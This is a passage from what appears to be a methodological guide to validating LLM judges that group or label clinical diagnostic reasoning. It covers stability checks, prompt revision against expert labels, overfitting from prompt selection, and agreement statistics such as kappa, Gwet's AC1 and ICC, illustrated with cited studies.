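An index shows how much two runs differ but not which texts moved. For that, a team can count how often each pair of texts appears in the same group. Suppose the judge sorts the six texts ten times and gives the first grouping six times and the second four times:

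| Text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | – | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 60% | – | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 40% | – | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 40% | 100% | – | 100% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 40% | 100% | 100% | – |

If a text has a stable place, most of its percentages are near 0% or 100%. None of text 3's percentages are near either, so it has no stable place. The average adjusted Rand index for these ten runs is 0.64, but it would be 1 without text 3. If some runs leave texts out, each percentage should count only the runs that included both texts in the pair.

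Clinicians can then read text 3 to find out why it changes groups. It may contain two arguments, or the judge may lack a rule for that kind of case. The team should also check which models wrote the unstable texts. If most came from Model C, the measured rate at which C rules out alternatives would depend on which run the team used.

The table also combines several runs into one result, much as an average does for scores. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 plans for a space mission five times each. A single score had a reliability of 0.75, and the average of five had a reliability of 0.94, where 1 is perfect. Groups can't be averaged, but a team can apply hierarchical clustering to the table, treating texts that rarely appear in the same group as far apart.

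Runs should vary much less once the team freezes a label set. Bagal and colleagues tested a system that looked up stored themes and labels instead of regrouping the records. With Claude Opus 4.8 and 1,000 records, 10% of its themes had no match in another run, compared with 77% when the model regrouped everything. The number of records in each matched theme never changed. But the researchers acknowledge that rebuilding the stored themes, which they did not test, could bring the instability back. A team should therefore test the stability of its groups before it freezes them.

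### Six runs on one transcript

*Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* (Jain, Suh and colleagues, 2026; first posted in December 2025) shows how a measure of stability can mislead. Jain, Suh and colleagues had three models list the themes of one interview, in which a therapist described combining art therapy with ketamine treatment. Each model read the interview six times at a temperature of 0.7, with a different random seed each time. The prompt included the seed number, so it also changed between runs, though this probably had little effect.

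The researchers treated themes as the same if their descriptions had a cosine similarity above 0.70, and kept those that appeared in at least half of a model's runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro had six such themes, which appeared in 50% to 83% of its runs. The researchers also reported an average Cohen's kappa above 0.80 for all three models, which they called almost perfect agreement.

These results do not fit together. The paper describes kappa as comparing which themes are present or absent in each pair of runs, and six runs make 15 pairs. If a theme appears in five runs, the two runs agree about it in 10 of the 15 pairs, or 67%. If it appears in three runs, they agree in only 6 pairs, or 40%. The same calculation for all the listed themes gives:

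| Model | Reported kappa | Runs in which each theme appeared | Agreement between pairs of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.907 | 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 3 | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 0.853 | 5, 5, 4, 3, 3 | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.842 | 6, 5, 4, 4 | 65% |

Kappa is never higher than raw agreement, so Gemini's kappa of 0.907 cannot have come from these themes. Adding the rarer themes that the researchers dropped would not explain it, because agreement on a theme that appears in some runs but not all is at most 67%. The ranking is also reversed, since Gemini has the highest kappa and the lowest agreement.

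The paper gives Gemini's average similarity as 95.3%, but the values it plots for Gemini's pairs of runs are mostly between 0.78 and 0.91. It explains neither this discrepancy nor the earlier one. Its software compares text strings for some outputs, so the kappas may partly measure similar wording.

The recurrence counts are more useful. Three of Gemini's six themes were missing from half of its runs, so a researcher who ran it once could easily have missed them. The study used a single transcript, so it cannot show how much themes would vary for other interviews or how a judge sorts many texts into groups. It also did not include a human analysis of the interview, so even a theme that appeared in every run might describe the interview poorly.

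### Repeatable and wrong

As in the earlier example of the suspected lung clot, a judge can make the same mistake in every run. Suppose it reads six explanations of why a patient probably has a clot:

| Text | Length in words | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | Risk factors |
| 2 | 55 | Risk factors |
| 3 | 210 | Risk factors |
| 4 | 60 | Ruling out alternatives |
| 5 | 190 | Ruling out alternatives |
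| 6 | 230 | Ruling out alternatives |

In every run, the judge puts the short texts (1, 2 and 4) in one group and the long texts (3, 5 and 6) in another, so the adjusted Rand index between any two runs is 1. The judge names the groups "focused reasoning" and "thorough reasoning", which sound like types of argument. Clinicians who group the texts by argument put 1, 2 and 3 together and 4, 5 and 6 together. The index between their grouping and the judge's is −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

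If the judge is grouping texts by length, shuffling them or rewording the prompt might never reveal it, because the lengths stay the same. The team would have to change the lengths, for example by cutting a long text to 50 words while keeping its argument. If that text then joined the short ones, the judge would be grouping by length.

Real judges make repeatable errors of this kind when they score. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges at temperature zero. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had repeatability above 0.95 but often chose an answer for its position. Both can be true of a judge, because one that always chose the first answer would have perfect repeatability. Each pair of answers appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each position half the time. Qwen chose one position about 69% of the time and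 Gemini about 63%.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared two small, older language-model judges with nine human raters on 300 answers. Llama 3 8B gave the same score in all three runs for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. Their scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively, while the human raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.967 on average. Llama's scores were also 23 points too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 100.

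## How the prompt is revised against experts' judgements

To improve its prompt, a team has to compare the judge's output with experts' labels and work out why the two differ. Repeating the run won't show the team what to change, because a judge that sorts texts by length can return the same wrong groups every time.

### The revision loop

Teams do this in different ways. A careful version has seven steps:

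1. At least two experts label the development set independently, without seeing the judge's labels or each other's. If the team has no label set yet, the experts sort the texts into groups of their own.
2. The judge labels or groups the same texts.
3. The team reads each disagreement and records its likely cause: an unclear definition, missing clinical knowledge, an error by the judge or an error by an expert.
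4. The team changes the prompt or the label set, and corrects the experts' errors. If a definition has changed, the experts relabel the texts that it affects.
5. The judge labels the development set again, and the loop returns to step 3 until the results meet a stopping rule that the team wrote in advance.
6. The team freezes the prompt, the label set and the version of the judge.
7. The experts label the held-out set, the judge labels it once, and the team reports the agreement, whatever it is.

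The causes in step 3 need different remedies. Suppose the label is "rules out alternatives" and the texts explain why a patient probably has a clot in the lung:

| Cause | Disagreement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear definition | The text mentions pneumonia but gives no reason against it. The judge applies the label and the expert does not. | Require a finding that counts against the other diagnosis |
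| Missing clinical knowledge | The text says the clear X-ray "narrows things down". The expert applies the label and the judge does not. | Explain in the prompt what a clear X-ray counts against |
| Judge error | The text rules out heart failure in its last sentence, and the judge misses it. | Have the judge quote the relevant sentence before it chooses a label |
| Expert error | The expert misses that same sentence. | Correct the expert's label and leave the prompt alone |

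Correcting expert errors can make a judge look better than it is. If the team rereads only the disagreements, every correction moves an expert's label towards the judge's, while mistakes the expert and the judge share stay in the data. The team should also reread a sample of the texts on which the expert and the judge agreed. Whoever settles a disagreement should not know which label came from the judge.

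*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of revising prompts with experts. It measures how far a model's explanation relies on the considerations that experts in the field find relevant. A judge splits the explanation into single claims and removes those that the input does not support or that do not help explain the answer. It then groups the remaining claims under the experts' criteria and labels how well each group matches its criterion. This grouping is a form of assignment, since the experts set the criteria first.

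A language model drafted the criteria from published literature. Experts in medicine, psychology and cosmology then revised them over at least two rounds per field. The experts left about 90% of the draft unchanged, so any gaps in it may remain.

The experts' most important objection was to the design of the task, in which the judge at first scored each claim separately, even though some criteria depend on several claims at once. One criterion for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, requires at least two warning signs from a list. An explanation might mention a fever in one sentence and fast breathing in another, and neither claim meets the criterion alone. Rewording the prompt could not fix this while the judge saw one claim at a time, so the researchers added the grouping step.

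The first grouping prompt was too selective and left many criteria with no claims. The researchers told the judge to be more inclusive and added examples in which most of the claims belonged to one criterion. They also replaced a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 with three labels (none, partial and complete), because the difference between a 0.4 and a 0.6 was unclear and the judge's scores varied from run to run. For the step that removes irrelevant claims, two explicit conditions worked better than words such as "important" and "useful", which had led to inconsistent decisions. Asking the judge for a short reason made its errors easier to diagnose.

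These changes are sensible, but there is limited evidence that they worked. Havaldar and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the earlier prompts. For the final prompts, co-authors who were doctoral students in machine learning checked the output for 35 explanations. They rated filtering and grouping at 0.87, counting partly correct results as half. Cohen's kappa between the students was only 0.40, so they often disagreed about whether the judge had done the task properly.

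### Adding rules and adding examples

A team that finds an unclear definition can write a more detailed rule or show the judge labelled examples. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on six open-weight judges. The texts were German clinical documents, such as discharge summaries and letters to cancer patients, rated by clinical experts. The judges scored single texts, chose between two texts and flagged errors, but did not group anything.

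The baseline prompt contained the criteria as the human raters had seen them. A second prompt added the detailed rules from the raters' training, and a third added example judgments. In a fourth set-up, three of the judges voted using the baseline prompt. Compared with the baseline, rules and examples had these effects:

| Task | Detailed rules | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring one text | Larger error for all six judges | Smaller error for three judges, slightly larger for one |
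| Choosing the better of two texts | Accuracy up 9.6 points for one judge, down 2.9 to 7.0 for three | Accuracy up for all six, by a statistically significant amount for two (10.1 and 14.2 points) |
| Catching clinical errors | Share caught up 7.5 to 10.2 points for four judges, down 9.8 for one | Anything from 16.7 points up to 14.8 points down |

Neither rules nor examples improved any judge's performance on all three tasks. The effect of rules on scoring is surprising, because the same rules had helped to train the human raters. Pakull and colleagues suggest that a judge already interprets words like "thorough" well enough, and that examples refine this interpretation while a long definition overrides it. This explanation is plausible but untested. The rules were also written for people, and nobody revised them in response to the judges' mistakes, so the result is better evidence about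 adding instructions than about a full cycle of revision.

A prompt can also improve one measure while worsening another. With detailed rules, one Qwen3 judge caught 90% of the passages that contained serious errors, the highest share in the audit, but it raised so many false alarms that it had the lowest chance-corrected agreement with the experts on that task (0.52). A team that revised its prompt only to catch more errors would have considered this prompt a success.

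Rewording the prompt also had limits. If the best-aligned combination of judge and prompt for each task had replaced the experts, it would have given a different score on 57.2% of decisions, picked a different winner in 41.7% of pairs and missed 10% of the serious errors. The judges were open models that a hospital can run on its own computers, so stronger closed models might do better.

Every change to the grouping prompt or the judge should be tested. A longer definition of "rules out alternatives" may help clinicians agree but make the judge worse, and a prompt that works well with one judge may not work well with its replacement.

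### Experts change their criteria as they read

The experts' labels can change, although the loop treats them as a fixed target. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this problem criteria drift. They watched nine people who build software with language models use a tool called EvalGen to check how well a model found well-known people and organisations in tweets. As the participants graded more outputs, they added criteria and changed what existing ones meant.

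The participants were not clinicians, and sessions lasted about an hour, but the reason for the drift applies more widely. People find it hard to list every requirement before they have seen how a text can fail. While grading, one participant found rules that the original instructions did not contain. Another thought that the tool should make everyone read at least 20 outputs first. Several went back and changed earlier grades.

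Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) found in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* that specialists' criteria drift too. Experts in nutrition and mathematics teaching, lay users and five language models each wrote criteria after reading only the prompt, then revised them after reading a model's answer. All three groups' criteria changed and became more alike, because everyone was now responding to features of the answer.

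Some of this drift is learning, because an expert who sees a mistake for the first time can write a criterion that catches it. But criteria that come only from the outputs can be too narrow. If none of the explanations in a development set mentions what the patient wants, clinicians may never create a category for it. In the same study, experts often wrote their fact-based criteria after reading the prompt alone, which is a reason to ask clinicians for a list of criteria before they see any reasoning texts and let them revise it afterwards.

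Drift can also make a good prompt look bad, and the team might then revise it needlessly. Suppose clinicians label 50 texts, and at first they apply "rules out alternatives" to any text that mentions another diagnosis. After 30 texts, they decide that the text must also give a reason against that diagnosis. If 10 of the first 30 texts have the label only because of the old definition, a judge that applied the new one perfectly would agree with the clinicians on 40 of the 50 texts, or 80%.

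Clinicians should relabel the earlier texts whenever a definition changes, but they may not have time. Reading a small pilot batch together before the main labelling begins should reduce the relabelling. They should label the held-out set only once the definitions are final.

Repeated revisions can also leave a team with too many criteria. *ValiAssist* (2026) describes a system that helps programming instructors check feedback written by a language model. One of its design goals is to find redundant and contradictory criteria, which can build up during checking. In a clinical prompt, one rule might put every risk score under "risk factors", while a later one puts a low score that excludes a clot under "rules out alternatives". The judge then has two instructions for the same text and may not always follow the same one.

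### Why the best prompt looks better than it is

Each trip around the loop produces another prompt, and the team naturally keeps the one that agrees best with the experts. Some of its advantage will be luck. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts, each of which would agree with the experts on 80% of all possible cases, and tests each on 50 cases. The standard error, the typical distance between a measured agreement and the true one, is:

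√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points

If 20 prompts would each agree with the experts on about 80% of cases in the long run, chance alone could make one score 74% and another 86% on a set of 50 cases. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would on average agree with the experts on about 45 of the 50 cases, or 90%. On new cases, its agreement would fall back to about 80%.

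The size of this illusion depends on how many prompts the team tries and how many cases it uses:

| Prompts tried | Cases | Average score of the best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 86% |
| 20 | 50 | 90% |
| 100 | 50 | 93% |
| 20 | 200 | 85% |

In practice, a team tests its prompts on the same cases, and this makes the inflation smaller. An ambiguous text will trip up most of the prompts, and an easy one will trip up few of them, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. Choosing the highest score exploits only the luck that differs between prompts. If the scores have a correlation of ρ, the average score of the best of 20 is roughly:

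80% + 10 points × √(1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.75, that is about 85%. If all 20 prompts made exactly the same errors, choosing between them would add nothing. But if the 50 cases happen to be easy, every prompt will look better than it is, and comparing the prompts will not reveal this.

Deliberate revision can inflate agreement more than this calculation suggests, because the team writes each new prompt after seeing what the last one got wrong. In an extreme case, the team adds the ten texts on which the judge disagreed with the experts to the prompt as examples, with the correct labels. The judge can then copy those ten labels, so agreement on the development set may reach 100% even if the judge is no better at labelling new texts. The team should therefore exclude any text in the prompt when calculating agreement.

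Software can also choose prompts by their agreement with people's grades, and the risk is at least as great. In EvalGen, an early example, GPT-4 writes several possible checks for each criterion, some as code and some as prompts for a judge model. The program keeps the check that best matches the user's grades. Shankar and colleagues tried this on 84 outputs from a model that extracted information from calls between doctors and patients. A common fault in the outputs was revealing personal details. Two of the researchers graded all the outputs, and EvalGen used 16 of the grades.

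The chosen checks caught only a third of the 27 bad outputs and wrongly rejected 10% of the good ones. A fully automatic system that received all the grades did no better and needed five checks instead of three. On product descriptions, EvalGen caught 73% of the bad outputs and the automatic system caught 49%, while both wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones. The main difference was that people had chosen EvalGen's criteria, so this result is better evidence for involving people in choosing criteria than for automatic selection. Sixteen grades are also very few for choosing between prompts. If a prompt's true agreement is 80%, the standard error with 16 cases is 10 percentage points.

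A program can try hundreds of prompts in the time a clinician takes to read a few texts, so it needs more labelled cases than a person revising by hand. One safeguard is to divide the development set, use one part to write prompts and the other to compare them, and record how many were compared.

### When to stop

People often stop revising for reasons that have little to do with the judge's quality. In the EvalGen study, participants stopped because they were satisfied or tired. Havaldar and colleagues revised their prompts until the experts were satisfied with the results. Specialists' satisfaction is some evidence of the judge's quality, but it is weaker evidence than labels they gave independently.

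A stopping rule should require several things at once:

- agreement with labels that the experts gave independently, on development texts that played no part in the latest revision
- a minimum for each label as well as overall, so that a common label cannot hide failures on a rare one
- no remaining disagreement of a kind that could change a patient's treatment
- no change to the definitions since the previous round
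- similar results when the team repeats the run
- a maximum number of rounds, and a plan for what happens if the judge still falls short

The minimum should reflect how well clinicians agree with one another on the same texts, because a prompt that matches one clinician much better than colleagues do has probably been fitted to that person's habits. The last requirement covers what happens if revising the prompt doesn't work. If the judge cannot separate two types of argument after six rounds, clinicians can label those texts themselves, or the team can merge the two types and report the merger.

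Showing that the outputs look stable meets only one of these requirements. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, warns that systems in which models check other models can become internally consistent while drifting away from human judgment. In the audit of German clinical texts, the more stable prompt for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the less accurate one. Adding examples brought the model's scores closer to the experts' but increased the typical spread between repeated runs from 0.286 to 0.363 points.

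In *PsychiatryBench*, Fouda, Hassan and colleagues (2026) compared two scoring prompts for their judge, Llama 3.3 70B, which rated how closely a model's answer matched a textbook answer, from 0 to 100. GPT-4.5 wrote one prompt, which gave fixed points for each part of the answer. Gemini 2.0 Pro wrote the other, which used examples and asked about the clinical reasoning as a whole. The team chose the Gemini prompt partly because its scores were more consistent and reliable across psychiatric tasks.

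That choice fits the audit's finding that examples often improve scoring more than rules do. But consistent scores could still differ from a psychiatrist's, and Fouda and colleagues write that validation by independent panels of psychiatrists remains essential. The judge was also one of the 15 models being compared, which is another reason to want human labels.

### Using the held-out set once

The held-out set gives a fair estimate only the first time a team uses it. If the team changes the prompt after a poor result, those texts become part of the development set, and the next estimate needs new ones. This can also happen unintentionally. Havaldar and colleagues interviewed experts to check the scores from T-FIX, then used the interviews to revise the medical prompts until agreement was high. That was a good use of the feedback, but the agreement is an independent test only if it is measured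 on new examples.

The held-out set also has to be large enough to estimate the judge's agreement with the experts precisely. If they agree on 40 of 50 texts, the true rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. If they agree on 160 of 200, the range narrows to 74% to 85%.

In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Health Care AI*, Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge conversations in which a language model played a patient with depression. The judge gave each medical fact in the patient's replies one of a set of fixed labels: accurate, inaccurate or unsupported by the patient's profile. The researchers developed the judge's prompt on 45 conversations that had no human labels. They then compared the judge with two human annotators, one of them a nurse, on 1,786 facts from a separate set of 100 conversations.

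Cohen's kappa between the language-model judge and the human labels was 0.78. It was 0.70 to 0.71 between the judge and each annotator separately, close to the 0.73 between the annotators. The prompt's developers had no human labels to fit, so overfitting to them cannot explain these figures.

Most of the facts were easy to judge, however, because the simulated patients usually described their conditions correctly. The researchers had therefore altered 292 of the facts slightly, for example by changing "hypertension" to "prehypertension". On these altered facts, kappa between the judge and the human labels was only 0.24. The judge matched the human labels about 77% of the time, but chance alone would have produced about 70% agreement because most of the labels were "inaccurate". Kappa between the annotators themselves was only slightly higher, at 0.30.

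The altered facts were the study's only sign that the judge was weak on subtle substitutions. Expert labels on a few such cases during development might have exposed this weakness in time to revise the prompt, although the annotators' own disagreement suggests that the labels needed clearer definitions first. A team that groups diagnostic reasoning can include similar tests in both of its sets, such as two explanations that differ only in whether a finding counts for or against a clot, and report the judge's agreement on them separately.

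## How well judging models agree with clinicians

After a team finalizes the judging model's prompt, clinicians check the model's answers on texts that were not used to revise the prompt. The design of this check matters as much as the agreement figure, because high agreement can come from an easy question, a rare category or clinicians who saw the model's answer first, as well as from a good judging model.

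### Four ways to check the groups

| What the clinicians do | Usual measure | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the texts into groups from scratch | Adjusted Rand index between their groups and the judge's | A sensible grouping that differs from theirs |
| Assign texts to the judge's groups | Cohen's kappa | Groups with clear definitions but no clinical use |
| Pick the odd one out | Share of correct picks, compared with guessing | Groups that differ in something trivial |
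| Approve finished groups | Share approved | Most errors |

Having clinicians sort the texts from scratch is the most independent check, because the judge's groups can't influence them. It is also slow, so a team might use 40 texts instead of 400. The clinicians need to know what the groups are for. If the judge sorts by type of argument and a clinician sorts by urgency, a low agreement index shows only that they used different criteria.

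At least two clinicians should sort the same texts separately. Suppose the adjusted Rand index between the judge and each clinician is 0.45. If the index between the two clinicians is 0.50, the judge agrees with each of them almost as well as they agree with each other. If it is 0.90, the clinicians largely agree on the groups, and the judge's groups differ substantially from theirs.

Clinicians who assign texts to the judge's groups should see each group's name and definition but not its members. A "none of these" option lets them mark texts that don't fit any group. A low kappa means a definition is unclear or the judge doesn't follow it. A high kappa shows that people can use the groups, but not that the groups are useful, because even a useless distinction, such as whether an explanation cites a number, can be clearly defined.

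In the odd-one-out check, a clinician reads five texts, four from one of the judge's groups and one from another, and picks the stray. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, so 28 correct picks out of 40 would be good evidence that clinicians can see a difference between the groups. But that difference may not be in the reasoning. If the judge had sorted explanations by length, as in the earlier example, the stray would be the only long text among four short ones, and clinicians would spot it easily. The team should choose texts of similar length about the same patient, and ask clinicians to explain each pick.

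Asking clinicians to approve the judge's groups is the weakest check. A clinician who reads a group called "ruling out alternatives" will look for signs of that in the texts and usually find some, since most diagnostic explanations mention another diagnosis. Clinicians who read one group at a time also can't see when the judge has separated texts that belong together. And if they approve 90% of the judge's groups, the team doesn't know how many bad groups they would have approved too. It can find out by mixing in decoys, such as groups in which it has swapped half the texts at random. If clinicians approve 70% of the decoys, their 90% approval of the judge's groups is weak evidence that those groups are good.

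*Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research* (Hill, Dahil and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much seeing a finished answer can affect agreement. The study compared how models and people coded the transcript of a focus group about an AI tool for patients with long-term conditions. To build the reference coding, one researcher decided which of 10 codes applied to each of 124 passages, and a colleague then reviewed the finished work. The two agreed on 99.0% of decisions (kappa 0.93). Two other analysts coded the transcript without seeing that work, and their kappas with the final reference were 0.25 and 0.42.

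This gap also arose partly because the panel had written the codes and the two blinded analysts had not. Even so, the 0.93 is not evidence that experts working separately would agree that well. Clinicians should record their own answers before they see the judge's.

Clinicians also shouldn't know which model wrote a text. *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) tested models that give second opinions on difficult cases. Six physicians rated the outputs in random order, without model names or any sign of which prompt had produced them, and each rated only cases in their own fields. The researchers also calibrated their judging model separately for each criterion, on 80 cases, and kept 30 back for validation. A team that groups reasoning can calibrate and validate its judge in the same way for each label, since a judge may label risk factors reliably and still confuse two other types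 of argument.

### How far clinicians agree with one another

A judge's agreement with clinicians is hard to interpret without knowing how well the clinicians agree among themselves. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) built a model that estimates the risk of death or sepsis in intensive care and gives reasons for each possible outcome. Two clinicians rated 120 explanations of 30 patients' risk on scales from 1 to 5. The explanations came from four sources: the new model, a version of it that gave reasons for only one outcome, GPT-5.1, and a written summary of the measurements that most affected a conventional model's predictions.

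The researchers used the intraclass correlation to measure the clinicians' agreement. This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the texts rather than between the raters. It is 1 if the raters always agree on a text's score and about 0 if their scores are unrelated.

| Quality rated | Intraclass correlation | Lowest and highest average among the four sources |
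|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.61 | 2.48 and 4.73 |
| Consistency | 0.35 | 3.28 and 4.72 |
| Correctness | 0.11 | 3.43 and 4.60 |

It is surprising that the clinicians agreed least on correctness, which sounds like the most factual of the three. One likely reason is in the last column. The sources differed least in correctness, and the intraclass correlation falls when the texts are alike, even if the raters disagree no more than before. For two raters, the simplest version is:

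ICC = (B − W) / (B + W)

B is twice the variance of the texts' average scores, and W is half the average squared difference between the two raters. In this invented example, the raters differ by one point on two of the four texts in both rows:

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied texts | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | 4, 3 | 5, 5 | 0.92 |
| Similar texts | 4, 4 | 4, 5 | 5, 4 | 5, 5 | 0.14 |

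Low reliability in clinicians' scores, whatever the cause, limits what a team can learn about its judge. If a clinician's correctness scores have a reliability of 0.11, even a perfect judge would correlate with them at only about √0.11 = 0.33, unless it shared that clinician's personal errors. For helpfulness, where the reliability is 0.61, the limit would be √0.61 = 0.78. If a team reported a correlation of 0.30 on correctness without the clinicians' reliability, a possibly excellent judge would look poor.

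Averages over many texts are steadier than single ratings. Across the 30 patients, the clinicians rated GPT-5.1 statistically significantly higher than the new model for correctness (4.60 vs. 4.35). So two clinicians can sometimes rank source models even when they disagree about individual texts. Their disagreement is a bigger problem for grouping, which depends on individual texts.

### Rare categories

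As shown earlier, kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when nearly all the texts get the same answer, as they do for a rare category. Suppose a judge and a clinician each decide whether 100 explanations argue from a patient's travel history:

| | Clinician: yes | Clinician: no |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: yes | 3 | 4 |
| Judge: no | 3 | 90 |

Raw agreement is 0.93, but chance agreement is 0.07 × 0.06 + 0.93 × 0.94 = 0.878, so kappa is only 0.42.

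Many researchers consider that too harsh for two raters who so rarely differ, and some report Gwet's AC1 beside it. AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement:

pₑ = 2q(1 − q)

Here q, the average share of yes answers, is (0.07 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.065. This gives a pₑ of 0.122 and an AC1 of (0.93 − 0.122) / (1 − 0.122) = 0.92. Nearly all the agreement on "no" counts as luck in kappa, but very little of it does in AC1.

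Neither figure is wrong, but AC1 can flatter a judge that never finds the category at all:

| | The judge above | A judge that always answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.42 | 0 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Travel arguments found | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The same thing happens with real data. In the thematic analysis by Hill and colleagues, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and QualiGPT, a coding tool built on ChatGPT, assigned the same 10 codes as the two blinded analysts. Both groups made 1,240 yes-or-no decisions per coder:

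| Compared with the panel | Models, average | Blinded analysts, average |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 93.5% | 92.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Share of the panel's codes found | 30% | 34% |

The panel applied a code in only 7.8% of its decisions. A coder who never applied any code would have agreed with the panel 92.2% of the time, with an AC1 of about 0.92, matching the human analysts on both measures. Hill and colleagues attribute the low kappas to the rarity of the codes. That explains part of the result, but there was also real disagreement, because both the models and the analysts missed about two-thirds of what the panel had coded (last row). The study is good evidence that the models assigned labels about as well as the two analysts did, but not that either group did it well.

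A team should report the counts for each category along with any agreement index. If a sample contains six examples of a category and the judge finds three, that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 88%, so rare categories need extra texts. Some of these should be texts that the judge did not give the label, so that the team can find cases it missed. The team should report results on the extra texts separately, because both kappa and AC1 change with how common the category is.

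### Tasks with a reference or clear rules

The highest agreement in a large clinical test comes from a labelling task with tight rules. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, studied an assistant that answers patients' questions before and after surgery at two Mayo Clinic sites. Two physicians separately classified each of 1,285 exchanges with 112 patients, and settled any disagreement by discussion, with a third if needed. Only then did the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classify the same exchanges:

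| Physicians' label | Exchanges | Judge gave the same label |
|---|---|---|
| In scope, answered well | 884 | 94% |
| In scope, answered badly | 324 | 91% |
| Out of scope, handled properly | 44 | 95% |
| Out of scope, wrongly answered | 33 | 85% |

The judge and the physicians agreed 93.1% of the time overall, with a kappa of 0.85. Among the 1,199 exchanges that both considered in scope, they agreed on the quality of the answer 93.9% of the time, also with a kappa of 0.85. The high overall agreement is therefore probably not due only to the easy question of scope, on which they agreed 98.8% of the time.

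The judge's prompt turned the physicians' rules into a decision tree, with examples and instructions for borderline cases, and the judge also received approved clinical guidance with each exchange. The researchers revised the prompt on 132 questions that physicians had made up, then left it unchanged for the real patients. The judge and the assistant were the same model, which could have made the judge too generous, but when it disagreed with the physicians, it was most often too strict. It rejected 50 answers that they had accepted, half of them because they didn't address exactly what the patient had asked. It also accepted 35 of the 357 responses that the physicians considered wrong, which is more worrying for patients.

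Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, tested directly how much a reference helps. They built MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 hard medical questions for which physicians had written out the reasoning step by step. Twelve source models answered the questions and explained their answers. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, took each expert step in turn and decided whether the explanation supported it. The score was:

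score = (expert steps that the explanation supports) / (all expert steps)

In the comparison condition, the same judge got the question, the correct answer and the explanation, but not the expert steps. It had to estimate how many steps the question needed and how many the explanation covered.

| | With expert steps | Without expert steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with experts' scores, by source model | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.01 to 0.27 |
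| Kendall's tau for the ranking of the 12 models | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| Average scores of the 12 models | 0.48 to 0.77 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

The experts' averages ranged from 0.45 to 0.76, so without the steps the judge's scores were far too high and barely differed between models. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so a tau of 0.88 means that the judge and the experts ordered about 62 pairs the same way. A tau of 0.06 means they agreed on about 35, little better than chance.

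This is the cleanest comparison of its kind, because the judge and the texts stayed the same and knowing the correct answer was not enough. The 0.87 correlation needs careful reading because the paper describes the experts' task in two ways. In one passage they decide for themselves which steps were necessary, and in another they look for the same written steps that the judge received. If they used the same list, the correlation mostly measures whether a model can find a given step in a text, which is easier than judging whether reasoning is good. GPT-4o-mini is also an old, small model, and a newer one might do better without the steps.

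One of the judge's errors was to give credit for a line of reasoning that the source model had tried and later rejected. A judge that made this mistake when grouping long traces would put a trace under a diagnosis that the source model had ruled out.

A reference helped less when the judges had to make broader assessments. Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) used 300 cases from South African public hospitals in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* For each case, a panel of two specialists made its own diagnosis. The panels then scored 330 other diagnoses against theirs, 300 from language models and 30 from the ward doctors. Three judge models (Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3) scored the same diagnoses, using the panels' diagnoses and reasoning as the reference, and the researchers averaged the three models' scores. A second set of human panels rescored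 30 of the diagnoses using the same information the models had.

The judges were stricter than the first panels, by 0.9 to 1.3 points on average on a scale of 1 to 5. They mostly kept the order, however. Spearman's correlation compares two sets of scores by rank alone, so it ignores this kind of strictness:

| Correlation with the first panels | Three judges, averaged | Second human panels |
|---|---|---|
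| Main diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| List of possible diagnoses | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Clinical reasoning | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Patient safety | 0.52 | 0.29 |

The second panels scored only 30 diagnoses, so their figures are very uncertain. On those 30, though, the judging models' scores for reasoning matched the first panels' ranking more closely than the second panels' scores did in nearly every random resample of the cases. The judging models and the first panels also ranked eight of the sources of diagnoses in much the same order (tau 0.78).

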